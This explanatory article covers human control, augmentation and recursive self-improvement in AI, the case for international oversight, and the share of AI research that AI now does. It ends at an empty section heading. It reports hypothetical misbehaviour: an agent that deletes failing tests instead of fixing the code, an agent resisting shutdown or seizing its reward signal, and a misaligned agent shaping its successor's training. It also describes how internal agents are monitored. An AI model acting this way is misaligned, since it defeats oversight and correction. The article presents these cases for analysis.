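# Human control and limits on self-improving AI in calls for international oversight

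## What do human control, augmentation and self-improving AI mean?

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to set rules for AI that apply across borders and to check that states and companies follow them. United Nations officials, governments and AI developers repeatedly make two arguments for it. One is that advanced AI should extend what people can do and stay under their control. The other is that AI able to improve itself could advance beyond human control, so states or companies must limit it. The main terms in both arguments are used broadly. "Human control" can mean that an engineer reads every line of code or only that an executive once wrote down a goal, and "self-improvement" covers anything from a chatbot correcting its draft to a machine designing its own replacement. How far the texts that states accept reflect either argument depends partly on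 which meanings those texts use.

### Models, agents and misalignment

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the usual measure of the scale of training. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

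An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code terminal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it only answers once. The survey uses "harness" to mean everything around the model (its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules). An agent can edit its own harness.

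Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. It doesn't require malice or a malfunction. Suppose a company tells an agent to get rid of failing software tests, intending it to fix the software, and the agent deletes the tests instead. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, argue that developers still have no clear method for training models to reliably pursue the intended goals.

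Loss of control is when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI listed three conditions for it: a bad goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The term also covers events short of a final catastrophe. Pistillo and colleagues use "bounded" loss of control for events that do great damage but that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.

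### How much control a person keeps

Human control is people's ability to direct, constrain and stop an AI system, and it comes in degrees. For example, a firm that runs an online booking service might have an agent maintain its software. Customers report faults, the agent changes the code, and the changes go live.

Under the tightest arrangement, a person approves each action. The agent drafts a repair to a broken button, and an engineer reviews it before the new code reaches customers. The technical literature calls this "human-in-the-loop". In a looser arrangement, "human-on-the-loop", the engineer supervises and intervenes when needed. Repairs that pass automated tests go live by themselves, while the engineer watches a log, inspects a sample and can reverse a change or shut the agent down. The firm can loosen control further by setting only the goal, such as fewer complaints by spring.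 The agent then decides what to repair, writes the code, checks it and releases it. Chen and colleagues call it a closed loop when a system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Speed is the obvious reason to loosen human control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 the company's Claude model delivered over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is one engineer's estimate, published by the company that sells the model. Still, an engineer who studied every fix would have lost much of the time saved.

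Formal control can also differ from actual control. An engineer who receives 300 proposed changes a day and clicks "approve" on all of them formally has the tightest control but in practice has almost none. Pistillo and colleagues write that reviewers facing that volume must either rubber-stamp the work or hand the review to more agents. They distinguish the functions that a company can delegate: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do and what to release. The booking firm could automate all its coding and still decide what to release. It could also have its programmers keep writing code while an agent sets the priorities, but then its people would not be in charge.

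Augmentation means using AI to extend what people can do while they keep the decisions. Having a person approve each action easily fits this definition. Having a person supervise the AI fits as long as the supervisor understands enough to overrule it, but giving an agent only a goal mostly doesn't fit. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres summarized the idea for high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing: "machines can inform, but humans must decide – and answer", as the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports.

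The idea of augmentation predates today's AI models. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called it Intelligence Amplification and suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. He thought it would be an easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone. He had also hoped to find it clearly safer, but he did not, writing that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Augmentation determines who makes the decisions, but not how powerful the result becomes or who gets to use it.

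### "Meaningful human control" and the EU AI Act

The demand that control be "meaningful" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes, head of the British disarmament organisation Article 36, coined "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law by one of the concept's originators. According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, campaigners and some states took up the phrase. Article 36 also wrote briefing papers for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty forum for such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2016) explained that in this debate the phrase means control over selecting and engaging targets.

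A background paper by Article 36 (2016) bases the requirement for human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. The paper then proposes four elements of human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

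Part of this reasoning applies directly to civilian agents. The engineer clicking "approve" 300 times is in a similar position to the soldier at the fire button. Article 36 also argues that, in equally complex environments, a machine that operates alone over a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable, so people have less control over it. The same is true of a maintenance agent that works unattended for a month instead of an hour.

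The laws of war attach human legal judgement to each "attack", which let the organisation Article 36 argue that a machine must not pass from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. Civilian AI has no such unit, so whoever drafts a rule has to choose between the line of code, the product release and the research project. Even for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), "meaningful human control" has yet to establish a clear and enforceable standard, according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* Article 36 would answer that it offered the phrase to structure a debate, not to conclude one.

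The European Union's AI Act comes closer to an enforceable rule. Its Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that the Act defines, and requires providers to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
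- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The provider must build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. For most high-risk systems this amounts to supervision, since the law requires a person who can step in but doesn't require approval of every output. The requirement is close to case-by-case approval for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is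 disproportionate under EU or national law.

Being aware of automation bias does not eliminate it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how the Act makes providers responsible for enabling that awareness, although the person overseeing the system usually works for the deployer. The Act's article on human oversight has a larger gap for the argument about self-improvement, because it governs a system in use and does not address who directs the research that produces the next one.

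### Three things that people call self-improvement

The booking firm's agent might change itself while it runs, by keeping notes on past repairs and rewriting its own instructions so that it works faster next week. Chen and colleagues sort such changes by how long they last. A revised answer vanishes when the task ends, an update to the model's internal parameters may last a session, and changes to the harness accumulate. But one influential result in their survey is that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that naive attempts can make their answers worse.

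When AI tools speed up human researchers, people still choose the problems and judge the results, while the AI writes code or runs experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites AlphaEvolve, which combined a language model's proposals with automated testing to improve algorithms, including some used in infrastructure relevant to AI development. The same work warns against reading too much into such cases, because saving effort at one stage of research need not shorten the whole cycle. For example, writing code faster does not shorten a three-week training run. Still, better tools help people build better tools, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes weak, non-autonomous loops of this kind as arguably already at play.

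The calls for limits mostly concern AI systems that run the research that produces their successors. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In mid-2026 it wrote that this had not yet happened, because people still chose which problems mattered, although Claude wrote most of the company's new code. Other writers use the term much more broadly. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies it to any process in which a system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes and then operates with them, which would include the note-keeping maintenance agent. A ban using that definition would also cover ordinary software products.

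Here recursive self-improvement (RSI) means a loop in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better. RSI has no clear starting point because the human share of the work can shrink gradually. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded refinement from open-ended self-improvement by whether the standard of success stays fixed and outside the system. An agent that rewrites code until it passes the company's tests is doing bounded refinement, but it moves towards open-ended self-improvement if it also rewrites the tests, because that changes what counts as "better".

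Much of this work happens during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company before or without releasing it publicly. A rule that applies only once a product goes on sale doesn't cover this use.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, makes the classic case for expecting such a loop to run away. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last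 invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's proviso assumes that people would learn the controls from the machine rather than work them out beforehand, which means they would already have to trust it. Yet his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway correctly but stopped short of its worst consequence, since such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

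"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine's ability to design a better one does not guarantee that each improvement comes sooner than the last. Improvements may get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats an explosion as a result that the feedback loop might produce under certain conditions, and stresses how long each cycle of the loop takes.

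In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the same mechanism without relying on a single machine that outclasses everyone. AI systems expand the effective research workforce, that workforce produces better AI systems, and these expand it further. Four frictions can slow this loop: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps such as long training runs that take time whether people or AI direct them. In the paper's model, once AI does all the research, the effect of diminishing returns depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if *r* is below 1 and continues at a steady rate if *r* is exactly 1. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there, provided none of the other frictions limits it.

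RSI therefore need not lead to an intelligence explosion, which requires a self-improvement loop strong enough for progress to keep accelerating. A loop with *r* below 1 would still be RSI, but its progress would slow down. Control could fail in either case, because the danger that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a misaligned agent that influences the training of its successors, does not depend on an explosion.

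### Limits, and who can impose them

Proposals to restrain AI use a few main tools. A red line forbids an AI behaviour or use whatever its benefits, for example "no AI system may copy itself to servers that its developer does not control". A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability that triggers a duty, such as a test, a report or a pause. Independent evaluation is testing by people whom the developer does not direct, and it can be used to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Verification lets others check that a party is keeping an agreement. Testing the models a government discloses is not enough for this, because the government could break the agreement with a model it hides.

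Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, can recommend that states regulate AI but cannot oblige them to. Its binding decisions mainly concern the UN's own affairs, such as its budget. It can also create bodies, as it did in 2025 with the scientific panel on AI, and adopt the text of a treaty, which binds only the states that join. The fifteen-member Security Council can bind all member states, chiefly when it finds a threat to international peace, and can then order sanctions or authorise force. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision. Neither organ regulates companies directly, so states have to impose any duties on AI developers through their own laws.

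## Why argue that AI should assist people rather than act in their place?

Advocates of AI that assists people make several separate arguments. One is that if people make the decisions, someone can be held responsible for them. Another is that people can catch a machine's errors before they do harm. A third, economic argument is that workers whom a business still needs keep their bargaining power. Finally, some AI researchers argue that a system without open-ended goals has fewer aims that could conflict with its users' interests. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and they don't all support the same kind of AI.

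### Licklider and Engelbart

An early argument for AI that assists people was mostly about efficiency. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. His evidence was a log of his own working hours in 1957, though he admitted that he might not be typical. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they would take.

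Licklider contrasted this partnership with "humanly extended machines", his term for systems that engineers had meant to automate fully but could not. Their operators help the machine, mainly by doing the jobs that proved too hard to automate. An engineer who clicks "approve" on 300 code changes a day is in roughly the same position, whatever their official role.

He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. An argument from efficiency holds only while the person still adds something, so people who want human control to last beyond that point need other reasons.

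Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen with help from a computer "clerk". When the architect tries out a layout, the clerk redraws it, looks up catalogue data and works out that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about the window. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person working with tools, language and methods, and a better computer would help little if the other parts stayed the same.

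Engelbart also wanted researchers to seek the quickest gains first, starting with tools for computer programmers, and use those gains to pursue the next ones. This is a self-improvement loop that includes people, and anyone who drafts a limit on recursive self-improvement has to decide whether the limit should apply to this kind of loop.

### Responsibility and errors

The argument from responsibility is based on the assumption that only people can explain a decision to those it affects and accept blame for it. The Catholic Church is a prominent advocate of this argument. In *Antiqua et nova* (2025), two Vatican departments wrote that responsibility for decisions made with AI rests with the people who make them, and that AI should complement human intelligence rather than replace its richness. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding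 the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on the condition of workers, and so also placed AI within the Church's teaching on labour.

This argument holds even if people decide no better than machines. If an AI system sentenced offenders more consistently than judges do, a defendant could still claim to be owed a decision by someone who can answer for it. Its weakness is that an institution can assign responsibility to a person who had no real influence over the decision. The researcher Madeleine Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash.

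The argument from error rests on the empirical assumptions that people and machines make different mistakes, and that the person has enough time and knowledge to notice the machine's. Licklider assumed something similar when he left people to handle very unlikely situations that no program covered. If the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the AI, or simply trusts it, the review delays the work and catches few additional mistakes.

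### Bargaining power

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that the choice between augmentation and automation affects who holds power. When AI lets people do things they could not do before, a business needs both the people and the machines, so workers can insist on a share of the proceeds and a say in decisions. When AI copies what workers already do, employers can replace them. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but the recipients would depend on whoever controlled the technology and would have little leverage if the owners stopped sharing it.

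One of his reasons is that a company can own and concentrate knowledge once it is in digital form. Economic knowledge has historically been spread across many people, because no employer can own what a worker knows and no single person knows enough to run a medium-sized business.

Brynjolfsson thinks that automation is also the less ambitious choice. He imagines engineers in ancient Greece who automate every job of their day, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have plenty of leisure but still lack modern medicine, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. He adds that median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, which he takes as evidence that technology has mostly augmented labour, though he says this pattern may not continue. Some of his evidence is dated. He cites a 2018 assessment of 950 occupations that found none in which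 machine learning could do every task, but it covered systems far weaker than the agents of 2026.

Brynjolfsson argues that skewed incentives steer companies away from augmentation even if it is worth more. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible, and managers find it easier to cut labour costs than to invent a new market. US tax law also favours capital over labour. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson would correct the taxes and fund training, and he says explicitly that the solution is not to slow technology down.

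Brynjolfsson's "augmentation" is not quite the same as people keeping control of decisions. A courier can be indispensable to a delivery firm while software chooses every route, and a judge can keep the final say even if AI replaces all the clerks. Protecting workers' bargaining power and protecting human control may therefore need different rules. Brynjolfsson admits in a note that it can be hard in practice to tell a technology that complements workers from one that replaces them, which is partly why he prefers broad incentives to rules about particular technologies.

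### Systems without goals of their own

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to keep running and to gather resources, because an agent that is switched off achieves nothing. An agent told to reduce customer complaints could resist a shutdown, even without fearing death, if it can work out that complaints will rise once it stops.

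Stating the goal more carefully helps only partly. Developers may still leave loopholes, as legislators do in laws. The system may also learn a different goal that produces the right behaviour in training but not in use. Or it might take control of its reward signal, and it would then have reason to protect that control.

Bengio and his colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a system that is intelligent but has no agency. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Developers would train it to explain the world, whereas today's training teaches models to imitate or please people.

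Even a forecaster can influence events, for example if its election forecast changes how people vote. The Scientist AI could therefore answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the outcome. Researchers could use it as a scientific tool, and a company could use it as a guardrail around an agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was below a limit people had set.

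The proposal is a research plan, so its safety claims are mostly predictions. One is that more computing power would make the system safer, which depends on training getting close to the single best solution the plan describes. The threat of irreversible loss of control is also unproven. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has shown the scenarios people describe to be impossible, and they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a severe risk of unknown likelihood calls for caution. A system with no goals of its own could also still help people do harm. For example, it could help a poisoner if it explained chemistry well enough.

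### Should anyone build superintelligence?

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow, and an auction bot acts on its own but can do little else. He would take more care with systems that have two of the three properties, and block those that have all three at or above top human level. He calls the remaining systems "Tool AI", which includes narrow expert systems and general systems that answer questions without acting.

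Aguirre leaves open the possibility of building more powerful systems later, if humanity as a whole decides to do so and knows how to do it safely. His position is close to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition until certain conditions are met. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive without AGI and treats this as a real drawback. He still thinks waiting is better, because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits later, while a mistake could be irreversible. The exceptions are people who would die in the meantime of diseases that AGI could have helped cure.

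Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to build superintelligence and confine it. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes systems that stay subordinate to people, tend to specialise in one domain and have limited autonomy. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company would accept less than maximum capability in exchange for control.

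Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer on how to contain a system that keeps getting smarter than people, and that the containment would have to work continuously and forever. He proposes specialisation, which he says makes the challenge less severe. But the first product on his list is a very general one, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, act and be productive.

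Bengio and colleagues take a position between Suleyman's and Aguirre's. They consider superintelligent agents too dangerous to build now, yet one of the three uses they propose for the Scientist AI is helping researchers build superintelligence more safely. A declaration that AI must "serve humanity" would therefore resolve very little of the disagreement, since Suleyman could sign it and continue his project while Aguirre could sign it and ask governments to stop that project.

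### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to measure how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The experiments produced 370 comparisons.

People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. On average, though, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone (by 0.46) when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone (by 0.54) when the AI outperformed people.

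In one of the experiments, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People seem to have known when to overrule the AI on the birds but not on the reviews.

The average losses came from decision tasks. In tasks that involved creating text, images or other content, the combination did slightly better on average, but these made up only about a tenth of the comparisons and the gain could be due to chance. The experiments varied a great deal, and nearly all of them used systems that are now obsolete, so the specific numbers are out of date. The dependence on relative skill is more worrying, because as AI improves, more decisions will fall into the group where a human partner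 lowered accuracy.

Later studies fit this picture, though they also used models that have since been overtaken. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent, using instructions that the researchers had written, so the doctors who could use it missed most of the possible benefit.

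The results look better for creative work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of pairs without it. This supports the claim that AI extends what people can do, but the experiment had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the people improved on the AI.

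Suleyman reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 per cent of a medical journal's difficult cases, while doctors solved about 20 per cent. If the gap were similar in a clinic, a doctor who often overruled the system would probably harm patients. The argument from error would then be a reason to let the system decide more often. The argument from responsibility would still be a reason to let the doctor decide, but that would lead to more wrong diagnoses, and its supporters would have to say how many they accept.

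### Automation bias and rules that require a human

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, takes two forms. People act on a wrong recommendation, or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured the first form by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell substantially, from 82 to 46 per cent.

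Working with AI may also weaken the skill that a reviewer needs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it to help find growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was observational, so the drop may have other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients or the workload.

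In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others insist that officials may depart from its advice, and others demand "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to think people can provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because a promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the official using it.

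Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and give the public a chance to review and approve its case. He wrote the proposal for governments, and a private developer that uses agents internally has no equivalent public to review its case. But the demand for evidence applies equally to an AI company that says its engineers supervise its agents.

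### Are tools bound to become agents?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger by building tools. His example was a navigation program that finds and displays the best route but leaves the driving to a person. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose out to agents.

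One argument against limiting AI to assisting people is economic. Advice is worth less than finished work, and a tool that waits for a person works at that person's speed and adds that person's wage to the cost. A company that lets its system act will outcompete one that does not. Another argument is that a system learns faster if it can act, by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. Learning to make these choices well also makes it better at answering questions, so a system that only answers questions would eventually give worse answers than one that acts.

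The economic half of the argument has held up well. AI companies now sell agents, and Anthropic's account of Claude's 800 fixes shows how much time a firm can save by letting them act. The other half proves less than it seems to, because a program that decides which part of a picture to examine next is making a choice, but that doesn't give it a goal in the outside world. Eric Drexler made a related reply in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, could deliver very advanced capabilities, including developing new services, without any one agent pursuing long-term aims of its own.

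Bengio and colleagues also answer the point about intelligence by arguing that a system can design good experiments from its probability estimates alone. It predicts which experiment would best separate competing theories, and this doesn't require an agent trained by reward. That seems right for designing the experiment, but someone still has to run it. If a laboratory connects the system to robots that automatically carry out the top-ranked experiment and feed back the result, the combined system uses tools over many steps, which makes it an agent in the ordinary sense.

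The other replies accept that the market favours agents and try to change the market. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine autonomy, generality and superior intelligence, and give more limited systems some protection from that liability. He would also cap computing power. Brynjolfsson would change taxes. Suleyman calls this a collective action problem, because developers of less safe models may be able to move faster, and says solving it requires coordination among companies and governments. If they are right, a company that prefers augmentation can't secure it alone and would need rules that also bind its competitors, including those in other countries.

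### What augmentation asks of a designer

An approval step is easy to build, since the designer only has to add a button that a person must press before anything goes ahead. Augmentation in Licklider's sense involves people much earlier, in deciding what the problem is and what would count as solving it. In the booking firm, staff would choose which complaints matter most and set the tests that a repair must pass. The agent would then offer several repairs and explain what each one might break. An engineer who sees only one finished proposal can accept or refuse it, but has had no part in framing the choice.

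The designer also has to find out whether the person adds anything. One way is to use the three-way comparison in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's work and measure the engineer alone, the agent alone and the two together. The firm could plant known faults among the proposed changes and count how many the reviewers catch. It could also ask them to write down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's. If reviewers catch almost nothing, the firm should give them fewer changes and more time, or move them to decisions where their judgement makes a difference. Engelbart included training in the system, and engineers may likewise need regular practice at repairing the software themselves so that they can still recognise a bad repair.

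*Keep the Future Human* asks for a guarantee covering whatever the agent does unattended. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. The strongest reason to believe one would be a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property, for example that a person can always shut it down. Such proofs are feasible for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre hopes that AI-powered proof software will extend them to much more complex programs, perhaps even AI systems.

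## How much does AI improve AI today?

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the coding and experimental work at Anthropic and OpenAI. The resulting speedup in AI progress is far less certain. Most published figures come from the companies themselves and mainly measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time, which may or may not lead to better models.

### From an idea to the next model

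A new model starts with ideas for improving the current one. Researchers turn these ideas into code, try them in small experiments, and add the ones that work to a large training run. They evaluate the trained model and decide whether to release it. They also use it in their work on the next one.

People still make most of the choices between ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents by research phase. Output grew in every category from January to August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Volume of text is a poor measure of planning, since deciding to drop a project takes one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

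Anthropic attributes more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026 to its AI model, Claude, up from low single digits before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though some disagree.

AI is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not carry over to real training runs, so the comparison between models is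 more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

There is less public evidence about large training runs, but agents clearly help keep them going. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that the 81-page system card, in which OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol and its safety tests, doesn't mention this help.

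Evaluation is partly automated. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge, and a check on past changes suggested that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. People at both companies still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Staff then use the new model to work on its successor, which completes the loop.

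### What the companies count

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures only the quantity of code. In March 2026 it asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

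People are not good at estimating how much AI improves AI. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited an earlier staff survey. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its sample size, its framing, its coarse questions and earlier research on how badly people answer such questions (METR, 2026). METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it.

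Other surveys give lower numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. It also cites a 2025 study in which AI made experienced programmers slower. The tools have improved since, so that study is weak evidence about current agents, but it is a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

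OpenAI measured how much work its researchers hand over to AI agents. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, the agents' total was below the staff's. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

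OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome.

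On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates different kinds of research work on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above.

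None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and calls it a prototype. Its ratings could change if staff wrote about their work differently, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced them.

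The supervision that AL4 requires is largely automatic. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. One monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Human supervision at Anthropic therefore can't mean that a person reads most of what the agents do. The company also reported that about 6 per cent of its research computing power went to safety work in a sample week in July, or about 12 per cent counting only research that AI carried out.

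### Can AI choose good research?

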